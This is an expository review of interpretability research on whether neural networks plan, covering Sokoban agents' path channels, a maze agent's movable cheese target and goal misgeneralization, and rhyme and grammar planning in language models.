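In *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels*, Taufeeque and colleagues found that they could often read the plan without a probe. They inspected all 96 channels in the three layers and labelled 59 as path channels. Of these, 20 represent the future pushes of boxes, 10 represent the agent's own movement, and 29 combine several directions. A strong activation at a square in a box-down channel means that the agent will push a box down from that square. Some channels represent this information with negative values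 or store it one square away.

Two boxes may have to pass over the same square in different directions. The network handles this with separate short-term and long-term channels. Short-term channels mostly cover the next 10 steps, and long-term channels cover roughly the next 10 to 50. If one box has to go right from a square now and another has to go down from it later, a short-term channel holds "right" and a long-term channel holds "down". Activity in the short-term "right" channel inhibits the short-term "down" channel. After the push to the right, this inhibition ends, and "down" moves into the short-term "down" channel.

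The network converts a plan for the boxes into moves for the agent in several stages. To push a box down, the agent must stand above it, so one kernel copies the box-down channel into an agent-down channel, shifted by one square. Other channels pick out the next move at the agent's current position, and another set spreads that move across the whole grid for the final network to use.

The researchers tested their labels by erasing what selected channels had stored from the previous step. The network could still recompute those channels from the current board and the other channels, but it lost any part of the plan stored only in the erased values. Erasing the 59 path channels reduced the solve rate on medium-difficulty levels by 57.6%, and erasing the other 37 reduced it by 10.5%. The comparison is slightly unfair because the first group is larger, but erasing 37 path channels chosen at random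 still reduced the solve rate by 41.3%.

They also edited the channels to change the agent's next move. Edits to the channels for box movement succeeded 86.3% of the time, compared with 82.5% for the earlier probe, a difference within the margins of error. For the agent's own movement, channel edits succeeded 53.2% of the time, compared with 20.7% for the probe. The researchers argue that the probes had mixed the channels that matter with others that only correlate with them.

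### One small board, step by step

The kernels that connect path channels explain how a route forms, as a simplified version of a board from the paper shows. With rows numbered from the top and columns from the left, a box stands at (1,1) and its target is at (3,3). Walls run below row 3 and to the right of column 3, and the player has room to walk above and to the left. The box can go down and then right, or right and then down, and both routes take four pushes.

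First, the encoder, which processes the image of the board, starts building both routes from both ends. It activates the down and right channels at the box's square. It also activates the right channel at (3,2) and the down channel at (2,3), because those pushes would put the box on the target.

Next, plan extension kernels lengthen these pieces. In the down channel, the forward kernel passes activation from each square to the one below, so that

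$$h'_{\text{down}}(r,c) \approx w\,h_{\text{down}}(r-1,c) + \text{other terms},$$

with a positive weight $w$. A box that the agent pushes down from (1,1) arrives at (2,1), and the agent can push it down again from there. The backward kernel in the right channel works from the other end. It passes activation from (3,2) to (3,1), because a push to the right from (3,1) would bring the box to (3,2). Weaker turn kernels join the two runs at the corner. Negative contributions at the target and the walls stop the runs from going too far.

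| Stage | Down channel active at | Right channel active at |
|---|---|---|
| The encoder starts the routes | (1,1), (2,3) | (1,1), (3,2) |
| The kernels extend them | (1,1), (2,1), (1,3), (2,3) | (1,1), (1,2), (3,1), (3,2) |
| One route wins | (1,1), (2,1) | (3,1), (3,2) |

Both routes are now complete, but the box can't move in two directions at once. In the short-term channels, each direction strengthens itself and weakens the others at the same square. The researchers call this mechanism winner-takes-all. To see how it settles a tie, suppose that $d$ and $r$ are the down and right activations at the box, and that each round of computation gives

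$$d' = 1.3d - 0.6r, \qquad r' = 1.2r - 0.6d,$$

with negative results set to zero. These weights are invented, but in the real network too, "down" strengthens itself slightly more than "right". If both activations start at 1, they become 0.70 and 0.60, then 0.55 and 0.30, then 0.54 and 0.03. After one more round, "right" is at zero. The losing route then fades, while the extension kernels keep the winning one active.

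On the board the researchers analysed, the network settled on a route at the box four ticks after both routes had become visible. When they set the kernels between the box-down and box-right channels to zero, both routes stayed active. These results provide direct evidence, which the 2024 study lacked, that the network holds simultaneous plans and has a way to choose between them.

### Dropping a route that hits a wall

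The same kernels can also undo part of a plan. Taufeeque and colleagues show this on a 20×20 level where a route grows backwards from the target and reaches a fork between continuing up and turning left. The kernels for straight lines are stronger than those for turns, so the route continues up, turns at a wall and then runs into another wall.

At that wall, the channel's activation becomes strongly negative. The extension kernels spread the value at one end of a path towards the other, so they now carry the negative value back along the route. This weakens the upward branch at the fork until the left branch can replace it. The new branch eventually meets the part of the route that has grown forward from the box, and the two together form a solution to the level.

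The researchers tested this account by forcing the activations at the wall to be positive. The bad branch then survived, and the plan went through the wall. They repeated the test on 512 levels, in places where a planned step had suddenly weakened next to a negative activation. Making the negative value positive prevented the weakening in 85.1% of cases for long-term channels and 48.9% for short-term ones. The short-term figure may be lower partly because those channels also use negative values to choose between directions.

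This backtracking is relevant to evaluation, the hardest part of Bush and colleagues' definition to demonstrate. The kernels predict where each push would take a box, and the negative values mark steps that the walls rule out. The agent can therefore form a route, detect that it fails and adopt another, rather than only filling in a single route gradually.

But the agent doesn't seem to compare the lengths of routes that work. In one experiment, the researchers gave it two unfinished routes, one 13 squares long and the other 7. When each was two squares short of completion, the agent chose the longer one. When the longer route was three squares short, the agent chose the shorter one. The agent normally prefers short routes because they are completed sooner, even though its training reward penalized every step. It appears to evaluate whether a route is possible, and only indirectly how good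 it is.

### Evidence in the weights

The findings about extension kernels are evidence from the weights as well as from activations. The forward kernel in the down channel contains the rule that a downward push moves a box one square down, and the network applies that rule on every board, not just the ones the researchers tested. Researchers therefore know which parts of this agent a geometric measurement should pick out.

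Taufeeque and colleagues used this understanding to make the agent work on larger boards. They replaced its final network, which only accepts boards of the original size, with a small probe that chooses the next move. On a 40×40 board, the route faded after 10 to 15 squares because training had made the kernels only strong enough for small boards. The agent solved the level after they strengthened the kernels that update and maintain the stored state.

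The paper's main text gives the strengthening factor as 1.4, but an appendix gives 1.2 as the factor that worked and shows the plan at 1.4 stuck in a loop, unable to backtrack. The researchers scaled a broad group of kernels that includes the extension kernels, and scaling only the kernels of the path channels worked less well. The result therefore supports the explanation of why long routes fade, but it doesn't show that the extension kernels are the only cause.

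To check that their account held for more than one network, the researchers trained four more from different random starting points. An automatic search for channels that predict future moves found 28 to 36 planning channels in each, compared with 38 in the original. All four networks had short-term and long-term channels and similar extension kernels on average, and most showed a clear winner-takes-all pattern. Individual kernels are less regular than the averages, and even in the original network, many spread activation to an extra square or have their pattern slightly out of place.

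A substantial part of the agent remains unexplained. The researchers found no clear meaning for 21 of the 96 channels. They can explain how the agent forms a route for one box better than how it orders its work on all four. For example, it sometimes switches back and forth between boxes to save steps, but they can't say how it decides when to switch. In some levels, moving the player by one square or slightly changing an obstacle's shape makes the agent choose a different plan, for no reason the researchers can connect to the best solution.

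## What a maze agent's target channels show about goals and plans

Researchers could read out a route square by square from the Sokoban agents. The cheese-seeking maze agent that Mini and colleagues studied in 2023 has a movable internal target, but their experiments don't show that the agent represents a route to it.

### An agent that learned two targets

Lauro Langosco and colleagues had trained the network for an earlier study. It has 3.5 million parameters and 15 convolutional layers. At each step it receives an image of the whole maze and gives probabilities for moving in each of four directions or staying put. Mini and colleagues note in a post about their work that the network has no memory, so it has to compute every move anew from the current image.

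During training, the cheese was always somewhere in the 5×5 region at the top right of the maze, and reaching it ended the episode with a reward of 10. Training lasted 200 million steps and used 100,000 mazes. When researchers later put the cheese elsewhere, the agent went to it in some mazes but headed for the top-right corner instead in others.

This is a case of goal misgeneralization. Brown and Young (2026), in *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, use the term for an agent that performs competently but pursues an unintended goal in situations unlike its training. Going to the cheese and going to the corner earned nearly the same reward in training, so the reward did little to favor learning one over the other. *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (2025) traces the idea for this kind of task to Hubinger in 2019. Elliott and colleagues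 later used a simplified version of the task to study the geometry of regret during training.

An agent's choices between targets can mostly follow a ranking, even in situations it never met in training. Brown and Young trained 108 agents to reach coloured shapes in small mazes, then gave them mazes with two objects to choose from. They fitted one score per object for each agent, and in about 90% of the pairs held back from the fit, the scores predicted which object the agent reached more often. Agents that trained on one object and then another still favoured features of the first.

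Mini and colleagues tested whether the cheese agent's choices were predictable too, using about 5,000 mazes with a "decision square", where the paths to the cheese and the corner split. A logistic regression on three distances predicted whether the agent would reach the cheese with 82.4% accuracy, compared with 71.4% for always guessing that it would. The agent was less likely to reach the cheese if the cheese was far from the corner in a straight line, or far from the decision square either in steps or in a straight line.

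The number of steps depends on the walls, so its influence suggests that the network takes the layout into account. Straight-line distance from the decision square shouldn't matter to an agent that simply follows the best route, so the researchers infer that visual closeness to the cheese attracts this agent. The regression is weak evidence for either influence, because accuracy stays at 81.9% without the step count and at 81.7% without the straight-line distance from the decision square. It drops to 75.9% without the distance between the cheese and the corner.

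### Channels that follow the cheese

About halfway through, the network has 128 channels, each a 16×16 grid of activations. The researchers looked at these channels on mazes with the cheese in different places and found 11 where the activity moved with the cheese.

They tested these channels by resampling, a form of activation patching. They ran the network on one maze but replaced the values of the 11 channels with those from another maze. If the channels carry only the position of the cheese, values from a maze with the cheese in the same place should change nothing. Across 200 mazes, resampling from a maze with the cheese in a different place changed the most probable move at the decision square in 40% of cases, compared with 11% when the cheese was in the same place. The channels therefore influence the agent mainly through the position of the cheese, but they also seem to carry other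 information.

The contrast was smaller when the researchers averaged the change in action probabilities over every open square in 30 mazes. The average change was 1.26% when the cheese in the other maze was at a random location and 0.88% when it was in the same place. For 11 other channels chosen at random, the figures were 0.54% and 0.60%. Moving the cheese changes the correct move at only some squares, so averaging over the whole maze would hide a large effect at a few junctions.

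The researchers then edited the target directly by choosing a square in the maze, setting the activation at the matching position in channel 55 to +5.5, and letting the remaining layers run as usual. The agent often went to the chosen area and ignored the real cheese, although the edit changed only one of the 32,768 activations in that layer. In other mazes the edit failed, much as real cheese sometimes fails to attract the agent.

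To measure this, the researchers removed the cheese and targeted each open square in turn. For a path of $n$ steps from the start to the target, they calculated

$$P = \left(\prod_{i=0}^{n-1}\pi(a_i \mid s_i)\right)^{1/n},$$

where $\pi(a_i \mid s_i)$ is the probability of the correct move at the $i$-th square. This is an average probability per step, so long paths don't score lower merely for being long. On 13×13 mazes, it averaged 0.647 when they edited channel 55 and 0.695 when they edited all 11 channels. These are not success rates. On a ten-step path, a value of 0.647 means only a 1.3% chance of walking straight to the target without a pause or wrong turn, and 0.695 means 2.6%. The edits also worked less well for squares far from the path between the start and the top-right corner.

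Placing real cheese on the target square worked better than either edit. The researchers take this as a sign of further cheese-tracking circuits they had not identified. Part of the gap may also come from the edit, since a single large number only crudely imitates the pattern that real cheese produces.

### Adding and subtracting targets

The researchers also steered the agent with vectors made from the network's own activations. Let $A(m, c, p)$ be all the activations in that same layer for maze $m$, with the cheese at $c$ and the agent at $p$. If $p_0$ is the starting square and $\varnothing$ means no cheese, the two vectors are

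$$v_{\text{cheese}} = A(m, c, p_0) - A(m, \varnothing, p_0)$$

$$v_{\text{corner}} = A(m^{+}, c, p_0) - A(m, c, p_0),$$

where $m^{+}$ is the same maze with a path opened to the extreme top-right corner. One formula in the paper reverses the order of the two mazes, but its appendix and a post by Alex Turner, who supervised the project, both give the order shown here.

At every step, the researchers replaced $A$ with $A + \alpha v$. At the starting square, subtracting the cheese vector gives the activations for a maze without cheese. At other squares it may not, because the agent has moved but the vector hasn't changed.

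In tests on 100 mazes, subtracting the cheese vector ($\alpha = -1$) made the agent much less likely to turn towards the cheese at the decision square. Adding the corner vector ($\alpha = +1$) made it more likely to turn towards the corner, and making both edits combined the effects. Adding the cheese vector did almost nothing to make the agent seek cheese more, and subtracting the corner vector did almost nothing to keep it away from the corner. Turner had no explanation for this.

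The vectors also worked in some mazes other than the ones they came from. A cheese vector worked in a new maze if the cheese was within about two squares of its original position. One corner vector drew the agent to the corner of a second maze, but in a third it seemed only to push the agent up and then right. Turner also found that the cheese vector worked in nearly all of the sibling networks that Langosco and colleagues had trained with larger or smaller cheese regions.

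It isn't clear whether the edits change what the agent pursues or what it detects. Subtracting the cheese vector often had the same effect as hiding the cheese, which suggests that it removes information about the cheese's location but leaves any tendency to seek cheese intact. The corner vector could likewise make the network respond as if a path to the corner were open. Either way, researchers can edit something in the activations that helps determine where the agent goes.

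### Why a target is not a plan

At a junction in the maze, the corridor that points towards the cheese may be a dead end, so the later layers must combine the cheese's location with information about the walls. They might trace a route, but there are other ways to choose the right corridor.

For example, the network could number each open square by its distance in steps from the target. At a junction numbered 9, the agent would take the exit numbered 8 rather than those numbered 10. This method reliably leads to the target, but it numbers every square, including those in dead ends, without marking the ones the agent will cross. A less reliable network could use rules of thumb about which openings tend to lead up and to the right. In all these cases, moving the target would change the agent's moves, so the experiments on the cheese channels can't distinguish between them.

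These experiments don't establish look-ahead either. The channels track where the cheese is now, even when the agent walks to the corner instead, so their activations don't represent the agent's future position.

The mazes also have no loops, so there is exactly one direct path between any two squares. The agent can choose between the cheese and the corner, but it never has to compare two direct routes to the cheese.

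A better test would use mazes with loops, where a short way and a long way lead to the same cheese. Researchers could train probes to predict, for each square, whether the agent will later cross it and in which direction. They would also need to train the same probes on the raw image and on a map of distances to the cheese, as controls.

If researchers found a representation of the agent's route, they could edit it to test whether the agent uses it. They would leave the image and the cheese channels unchanged and, in the route representation, mark a square far along the short path as one the agent will not cross. An agent that uses the route should then take the long path at the fork, well before it reaches the edited square. Bush and colleagues' steering experiments in Sokoban followed this logic.

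To show that the agent compares routes, researchers would have to find both routes in its activations before the network settles on a move. They would also have to show that making one route worse shifts the choice through those representations. Because the agent has no memory, they would look for this across the layers of a single pass. They might also have to train a new agent on mazes with loops, because the old one could fail simply because such mazes are unfamiliar.

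### Routes in other maze solvers

Later studies of maze-solving networks have found maps, targets and some information about paths. Oozeer, Erisken and Rigg (2024), in *Bilinear Convolution Decomposition for Causal RL Interpretability*, trained a similar cheese agent with layers that are easier to analyse. Their probes detected almost perfectly whether cheese was at one specific square. But the probe on the first layer did about as well as those on later layers, so the result may show little more than that the cheese is visible in the image. The study did not test for routes.

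In *Transformers Use Causal World Models in Maze-Solving Tasks*, Spies, Edwards and colleagues (2024) studied transformers that read a maze as a list of connected squares and write out the path. The researchers found features in the models that represent individual connections. Switching on the feature for a connection that wasn't in the maze could make a model continue the path as if it were. This is causal evidence that the models use an internal map. A planner would need one, but a map includes the dead ends as well as the route, so having one doesn't show that a model has planned which way to go.

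Other networks output the whole path, so we would expect their activations to contain information about it, and it is more useful to ask how they find it. *On Logical Extrapolation for Mazes with Recurrent and Implicit Networks* (2024) compared one such network with dead-end filling, a method that repeatedly blocks off any square with only one exit, apart from the start and the goal. In a maze without loops, only the route remains. The network gave the same output as this method on 98.8% of 143,000 mazes, including mazes where the method fails. Matching outputs don't prove that the network uses the same steps, but they show that a network could find a route by elimination, without comparing candidate routes.

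In *Continuous Memory Machines* (2026), a network's attention follows the path through a 39×39 maze as the network predicts the moves. The experiment didn't test whether the predictions depend on this attention pattern.

*Dissecting Hierarchical Reasoning Models* (Rodrigues and Kang, 2026) did test for dependence. The network it studies repeatedly updates two internal states, one slow and one fast, before giving a path through a 30×30 maze. Probes on either state predicted with over 90% accuracy whether the path was valid, but removing the probes' directions did no more damage than removing random ones. Replacing the fast state with one from another maze reduced the share of valid paths by 43 to 56 percentage points from step 4 onwards. The fast state therefore carries information specific to the maze, and Rodrigues and Kang describe it as an intermediate path. However, the replacement could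 also do damage by supplying the wrong walls.

Language models can solve mazes by writing out their search. *From Pixels to BFS* (2026) found that large multimodal models turn a picture of a maze into a text grid and then try out paths step by step in words. This search can be read without looking at activations. Arghal and colleagues looked for plans inside the language model GPT-OSS-20B as it moved across a grid. Using activations recorded before the model began its written reasoning, their best probe predicted the next five moves exactly in 7.3% of cases. Random guessing would succeed in 0.1%, but this is a weak baseline because a path towards a known goal often continues in the same direction. Patching activations in a single layer did not change the model's behaviour.

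The closest work to the missing test comes from neuroscience. Jensen, Doohan and colleagues (2026), in *A mechanistic theory of planning in prefrontal cortex*, trained recurrent networks on a small grid where the reward at each location changed at every step. Following the best path could mean giving up a reward now for a larger one later. The networks learned separate representations of where they would be after one move, two moves and so on, and linear decoders could recover the whole path before the first move.

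The researchers then tested a case with two good paths of similar value. Strongly boosting one location on the slightly worse path switched the whole represented path to that one, including steps they had not boosted. A weak boost did not, and when they removed the strong boost, the network returned to the better path. These results show that the steps are linked together as a route, and that the network settles on the better of two routes. The weights also fit this account, since the connections between the representations of successive steps closely matched the map of which locations were adjacent.

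Networks that Jensen and colleagues trained on simpler tasks, with a fixed or moving goal, didn't reliably learn to represent future steps. The cheese agent's task resembles the fixed-goal version because the cheese doesn't move during an episode. The agent also receives the whole maze as input at every step, whereas these recurrent networks received the reward information only before they started moving and had to retain what they needed. So a network trained like the cheese agent may have had little need to learn a route.

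## The case for planning in activations: rhyme and grammar in language models

Like the maze agent, a language model writing verse can put off each decision until it is needed, because it can use all the text so far each time it chooses a word. Given the line "He saw a carrot and had to grab it", Claude 3.5 Haiku continues, "His hunger was like a starving rabbit". The model may have looked for a rhyme only when it reached the last word, or it may have chosen "rabbit" before writing "His" and built the line to end with it.

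### How an attribution graph is built

Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) traced this couplet with an attribution graph in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*. They work at Anthropic, which develops the Claude models.

Like Leela's network, a language model alternates between attention and feed-forward blocks, but it processes positions in the text instead of squares. The researchers considered the neurons in the feed-forward blocks too hard to interpret, because one neuron often serves several unrelated functions. They trained a replacement for the blocks, called a cross-layer transcoder, with 30 million features. Only a few features are active on any given input, and researchers label a feature by looking at texts that activate it strongly. For example, a "rabbit" feature is active on text about rabbits.

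The replacement is imperfect, so for each prompt the researchers add error terms that make up the difference from the original model. They also copy the attention patterns from the original model's run and hold them fixed. This simplifies the mathematics a great deal. Once the attention patterns and a few scaling factors are fixed, the input $u_t$ to any feature $t$ is a plain sum:

$$u_t = b_t + \sum_s z_s\,w_{s\to t}.$$

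Here $z_s$ is the activation of an earlier feature, prompt word or error term $s$, $w_{s\to t}$ is the combined strength of all direct connections from $s$ to $t$, and $b_t$ is a constant. The direct effect of $s$ on $t$ is $z_sw_{s\to t}$. For example, using invented numbers, a "rabbit" feature at the line break might have an activation of 4 and a connection of 0.5 to a later feature that promotes saying "rabbit". The earlier feature would contribute 2 to the later feature's input. If the total input were 3.5, the graph would show that more than half of it came directly from the line break.

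The researchers calculate these effects backwards from the word the model produced, remove the features and connections that contribute little, and group features with similar meanings by hand. Because the attention patterns are held fixed, the graph can show that information travelled from the line break to a later word, but not why the model attended to the line break.

The graph describes the replacement model, so it only provides hypotheses about how the original model works. To test one, the researchers suppress a group of features in the original model, or add a group from another prompt, and check whether the output changes as predicted. This procedure guarantees some of the predicted changes in other features, so they give most weight to changes in the output text.

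Anthropic's researchers got a satisfying explanation from the method for about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and they present their examples as successes rather than a representative sample. Anthropic said at the time that analysing a prompt of tens of words took a few hours of human effort.

### The carrot couplet in Claude 3.5 Haiku

Lindsey and colleagues found evidence that Haiku considered candidate rhymes before it began the second line, although they had expected it to improvise. They traced "rabbit" back through the graph to the line break, where features for the sound of "grab it" activated features for "rabbit" and "habit". The "rabbit" features then supported the choice of the final word.

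To test whether the position mattered, the researchers suppressed the "rabbit" and "habit" features and added a "green" feature from another poem, at one token position at a time. Only the edit at the line break changed the final word.

They also traced what led the model to write "like" in the middle of the line. The "rabbit" features at the line break had promoted features for comparisons, which often introduce an animal. When the researchers suppressed "rabbit", the model wrote a line ending in "habit" instead, such as "His hunger was a powerful habit". This is good evidence of what Hanna and Ameisen call backward planning, because changing the planned word also changed the words before it.

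The researchers then added "rabbit" or "green" in a random sample of 25 poems, and the model ended its line with the added word in 70% of cases. For example, after a first line ending in "gentle light", adding "green" produced "Upon the meadow's verdant green". The added word usually didn't rhyme, so the edit could override the rhyme scheme. One of the published successes for "rabbit" ends in "hare", which suggests the scoring was somewhat lenient.

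*On the Biology of a Large Language Model* found features for planned words in only about half of the poems it examined. The transcoder may lack features for some words, or the model may not always plan. The evidence also doesn't establish planning in the strict sense. Claude 3.5 Haiku had two candidate rhyme words active at once, but the experiments don't show that it worked out what line each would need and chose between them on that basis.

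### Choosing "an" because of "accountant"

Hanna and Ameisen looked for a simpler version of the same behaviour in five Qwen-3 models with 0.6 to 14 billion parameters. In one task, the model had to choose between "a" and "an" before writing a noun such as "accountant".

The 14-billion-parameter model predicted "an" in more than 80% of the cases that needed it. The two smallest models always predicted "a", which is far more common in English. Performance rose steadily across the sizes in between. In the largest model's attribution graphs, features for "accountant" activated features that promote "an".

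When the researchers set the "accountant" features to zero, the models got worse at choosing "an". Raising the features to five times their usual activation greatly improved performance on the cases the models had got wrong. Neither edit had much effect when the right answer was "a", presumably because the models predict "a" by default. The edits also worked in the models with 4 and 8 billion parameters, where the researchers describe the mechanism as nascent.

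The "accountant" feature seems to influence "an" mostly through intermediate features that prepare the article. When the researchers repeated the edits while holding all other features fixed, the effects became much weaker. The simpler explanation, that the feature raises the probability of "an" directly because the words often occur together, therefore probably doesn't account for most of the influence.

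A second task makes it less likely that the model is instead treating "an accountant" as a single unit. After "There were 5 dogs but 4 left. Now there", the model has to write "is" because the answer is 1, and "is 1" is an unlikely unit. Features for the answer influenced the verb here too. The experiments were less successful in a third task, choosing between the Spanish articles "el" and "la".

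These models planned one word ahead, whereas Haiku had planned a whole line. Hanna and Ameisen also tested couplets, using 985 first lines, and found that the largest model rhymed about 60% of the time. Unlike Haiku's, its attribution graphs showed little sign of a plan at the start of the second line. Near the end of that line, features that detect an approaching line ending made the model attend back to the first line and retrieve the sound it had to match. On the carrot couplet, such a model would write most of "His hunger was like a starving" before the sound of "grab it" had much influence.

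### Does the rhyme shape the rest of the line?

In *What's the Plan?* (2026), Maar, Paperno and colleagues tested 23 open models with 1 to 32 billion parameters and described implicit planning as universal among them.

They didn't use transcoders. They collected first lines from ten families of rhymes, and for each pair of families they calculated a steering vector

$$v = 1.5\,(\bar h_{\text{new}} - \bar h_{\text{old}}),$$

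where $\bar h_{\text{old}}$ and $\bar h_{\text{new}}$ are average activations at the end of first lines with the old and new rhymes. They added $v$ at a single token and let the model write the second line. In all but the weakest models, steered lines hit the new rhyme about as often as ordinary lines hit the correct one.

This shows that a representation at the end of the first line controls a word several tokens later, which satisfies the forward half of the definition. To test the backward half, the researchers removed the first line and the last word of the second, then had the model fill in the missing word. For the carrot couplet, the prompt would be only "His hunger was like a starving". If the model still supplied a word that rhymed with "grab it" unusually often, the line must have been leading towards that rhyme.

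All 23 models passed this test by producing the right rhyme more often than rhymes from other families appeared by chance. Steered lines led to the new rhyme about as strongly as unsteered lines led to the original one.

Hanna and Ameisen's version of the test was harder to pass. They steered Qwen-3 towards a new rhyme, as if the first line of the carrot couplet ended in "bite", and the largest model reached the new rhyme about 40% of the time. They then removed the last word from the new second line and from the original one, and had the steered model complete each. If the model had written the new line to prepare for a word like "night", it should have reached the rhyme more often from that line than from the original, "His hunger was like a starving". It reached the rhyme equally often from both, so they found forward planning but little backward planning.

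The two findings are compatible. Maar and colleagues removed the steering and the first line before measuring, then counted any improvement over chance. Hanna and Ameisen left the steering on, and it may have been strong enough to produce the rhyme from almost any line, which would hide a modest effect of the wording.

The test that all 23 models passed also can't show when the rhyme began to matter. In a line that ends "in the night", the earlier words make "night" likely, but a model could write that line by choosing the rhyme only three words from the end. Hanna and Ameisen found features that work at roughly this range in a minority of couplets. Maar and colleagues identified two attention heads in Gemma 2 9B that carry the rhyme into the second line, and these also mattered mostly near the end of that line. Planning over the last few words may therefore be widespread among open models,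 even if they don't plan as early as Haiku, which seems to choose "rabbit" before it writes "His".

The grammar results differ for a similar reason. Maar and colleagues asked models questions with answers such as "an eye" or "a heart" and steered them at the question mark. In all 23 models, this shifted the balance between "a" and "an" toward the one that fit the new answer. Hanna and Ameisen's smallest models wrote "a" almost every time without steering, but a small model can do that and still show such a shift when steered strongly.

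### The last word or the line break

In the carrot couplet, editing the activations at "grab it" can't distinguish a model that chooses "rabbit" early from one that looks back for the rhyme sound only at the end of the second line. The edit changes the sound that the second line has to match, so both models would respond equally strongly. An edit at the line break after "grab it" leaves the activations at "grab it" unchanged. If this edit still redirects the rhyme, the model must be using something stored at the line break.

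Maar and colleagues chose the position and layer that worked best for each pair of rhymes. Steering at the last word worked in every model, but steering at the line break had a pronounced effect only in Gemma 2 9B and Gemma 3 27B.

Ma and Rui then compared the two positions in 14 models from the Qwen3, Gemma-3 and Llama-3 families. In many of the models, their probes at the line break could predict the coming rhyme, and the signal was generally stronger in larger models. To see whether the models used this information, they patched in activations from a second prompt whose first line ended in a different word. For example, when they replaced activations from a line ending in "fright" with those from a line ending in "fear", the model wrote "and hoped that someone would appear".

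They counted how often the new line took the second prompt's rhyme. These are some of the results when they patched every layer at once:

| Model | Patch at the last word | Patch at the line break |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-32B | 76% | 1% |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 75% | 2% |
| Gemma-3-12B | 90% | 0% |
| Gemma-3-27B | 85% | 67% |

Patching one layer at a time in Gemma-3-27B showed that influence over the rhyme moves from the last word to the line break around layer 30. In early layers, patching the last word redirected the rhyme and patching the line break did not. At layer 33, patching the line break redirected 63% of lines.

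The researchers traced this transfer to five attention heads in layers 28 and 30, which attend from the line break to the last word. They fed these heads the activations of the other rhyme word, recorded the heads' outputs at the line break, and inserted only those outputs into an otherwise normal run. This redirected 57% of lines, which is about 90% of the effect of replacing everything at the line break. Patching only the top one, two or three heads did almost nothing, and patching randomly chosen heads had no effect.

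The percentages are rough because they come from five pairs of prompts with 20 samples each, and the 95% interval for the 63% figure runs from 48% to 78%. But the difference from the other models is much larger than this uncertainty, and Maar and colleagues had found the same model unusual using different prompts and a different intervention.

Gemma may store a sound at the line break rather than a chosen word such as "rabbit", since the patches changed the family of rhymes. Ma and Rui also scored only the last word of each line, and their prompts supplied the first three words of the second line. Their results therefore establish early forward planning in Gemma-3-27B, but do not show whether the model writes the whole line towards the rhyme.

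### A replication that changed its meaning

Smaller models at first seemed to reproduce the Haiku result. *What Is the Minimum Architecture for Prolepsis?* reported that editing sparse features redirected rhymes in Gemma 2 2B and Llama 3.2 1B, and that the edit worked at only one position. According to a July 2026 correction, this position was the last token of the prompt, immediately before the rhyme. An edit there can make a word more likely to come next whether or not the model had planned anything.

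*Planning or Improvisation?* (Jacopin, 2026) ran a more demanding test. It ended the prompt at the line break, so that the models had to write a whole line, and edited the features at that point. In Gemma 2 2B, the word added by the edit became the first word of the new line in 703 of 720 samples, but the rhyme at the end hardly changed. In one typical line, "Around the beach he soon found out", "around" was the added word and "out" kept the original rhyme.

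In the carrot couplet, this would be like adding "green" at the line break and getting a line that begins with "Green" but still ends in "rabbit". That line would count as a success if the experiment checked only whether the added word appeared somewhere in it.

Jacopin had selected features by the words they promote, whereas Lindsey and colleagues traced them back from a finished poem, so Jacopin's features could have been the wrong ones. To rule this out, Jacopin dropped the transcoder and replaced all of Gemma 2 2B's activations at the line break with those from a poem that differed only in the last word of its third line. The fourth line took the other poem's rhyme in 11 of 1,260 samples, compared with 4 without the replacement. The test was large enough to detect a redirection rate of about 1.4%.

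The line break therefore seems to carry little or no usable plan in this small model. Jacopin says the result limits how far the Haiku finding extends but doesn't refute it. Size probably matters, since the line break is influential in Gemma 2 9B but not in Gemma 2 2B. But size can't be the whole explanation, because Llama-3.1-70B is far larger than Gemma-3-27B and still relies on the last word.

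### The couplet in newer Claude models

Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni et al., 2026) returns to the carrot couplet with a method that describes activations in ordinary language. The method trains one copy of a model to turn an activation into a short text and another copy to reconstruct the activation from that text. The training rewards texts that allow an accurate reconstruction.

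They applied this to Claude Opus 4.6 at the line break after "grab it", and the resulting text repeatedly mentioned a rabbit. They edited the text, changing "rabbit" to "mouse", "habit" to "house" and "carrots" to "cheese". They then converted both versions back into activations and used the difference between them to steer the model at the line break. With strong enough steering, "rabbit" disappeared, and "mouse" and "house" became the most common endings.

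The edit worked about half the time, and some of the lines were garbled, with phrases such as "that of a mouse in a house of a cat". One of the better results was "His hunger was like a ferocious mouse". This shows that the line break influences the ending, but "His hunger was like a" fits "mouse" as well as "rabbit", so the example is weaker evidence of backward planning than Haiku's switch to "habit".

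Replacing the whole activation with the edited version had no effect on Opus 4.6, but the same procedure consistently produced "mouse" in Haiku 3.5 at the layer where Lindsey and colleagues had located the plan. The researchers suggest that the plan in Opus may be most influential at a different layer or spread across several tokens, or that the reconstruction may have lost part of it. The texts also contain errors. The one for this couplet mentioned a white jacket that is not in the prompt. Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) recommends reading such texts for recurring themes and checking them by other methods.

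Two months later, Anthropic described another method, which looks for words that a model is poised to say. *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* calls it the Jacobian lens. For each layer $\ell$, it calculates the average effect of a small change in an activation on the final layer, at the same position or any later one:

$$J_\ell = \mathbb{E}\!\left[\frac{\partial h_{\text{final},t'}}{\partial h_{\ell,t}}\right], \qquad t' \ge t.$$

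The average covers a thousand prompts. Researchers can multiply an activation by $J_\ell$ and pass the result to the model's normal output stage to get a ranked list of words that the activation tends to make the model say, now or later. They can also swap two words in the activation, such as "rabbit" and "habit", without changing the rest of it.

According to Anthropic's *A global workspace in language models* (2026), the planned rhyme is present in this form at the start of the second line, and replacing it with another word changes the whole line. This result is closer to the original Haiku finding than the mouse experiment is, although the summary doesn't include a success rate for couplets.

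The researchers also removed the most active of these word representations throughout the text. Claude still wrote fluently, but it rhymed worse than a much smaller, intact model. The removal also nearly eliminated its multi-step reasoning, so its rhyming may have suffered because a more general ability was damaged, rather than a plan for the line.

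## The case that these findings show less than planning

A sceptic can accept almost every measurement from the chess, Sokoban, maze and language networks and still doubt that any of these networks plans, because most of the findings have alternative explanations. Some of these explanations are much easier to rule out than others.

### Predicting a response is not the same as planning it

Hanna and Ameisen use the example of a model that counts 0, 2, 4, 6 to argue that decoding a model's future output is not enough to show planning. *Emergent Response Planning in LLMs* (Dong, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) had defined "response planning" by such decoding. A model meets that definition if a probe on its activations for the prompt can predict a property of the whole response better than a baseline.

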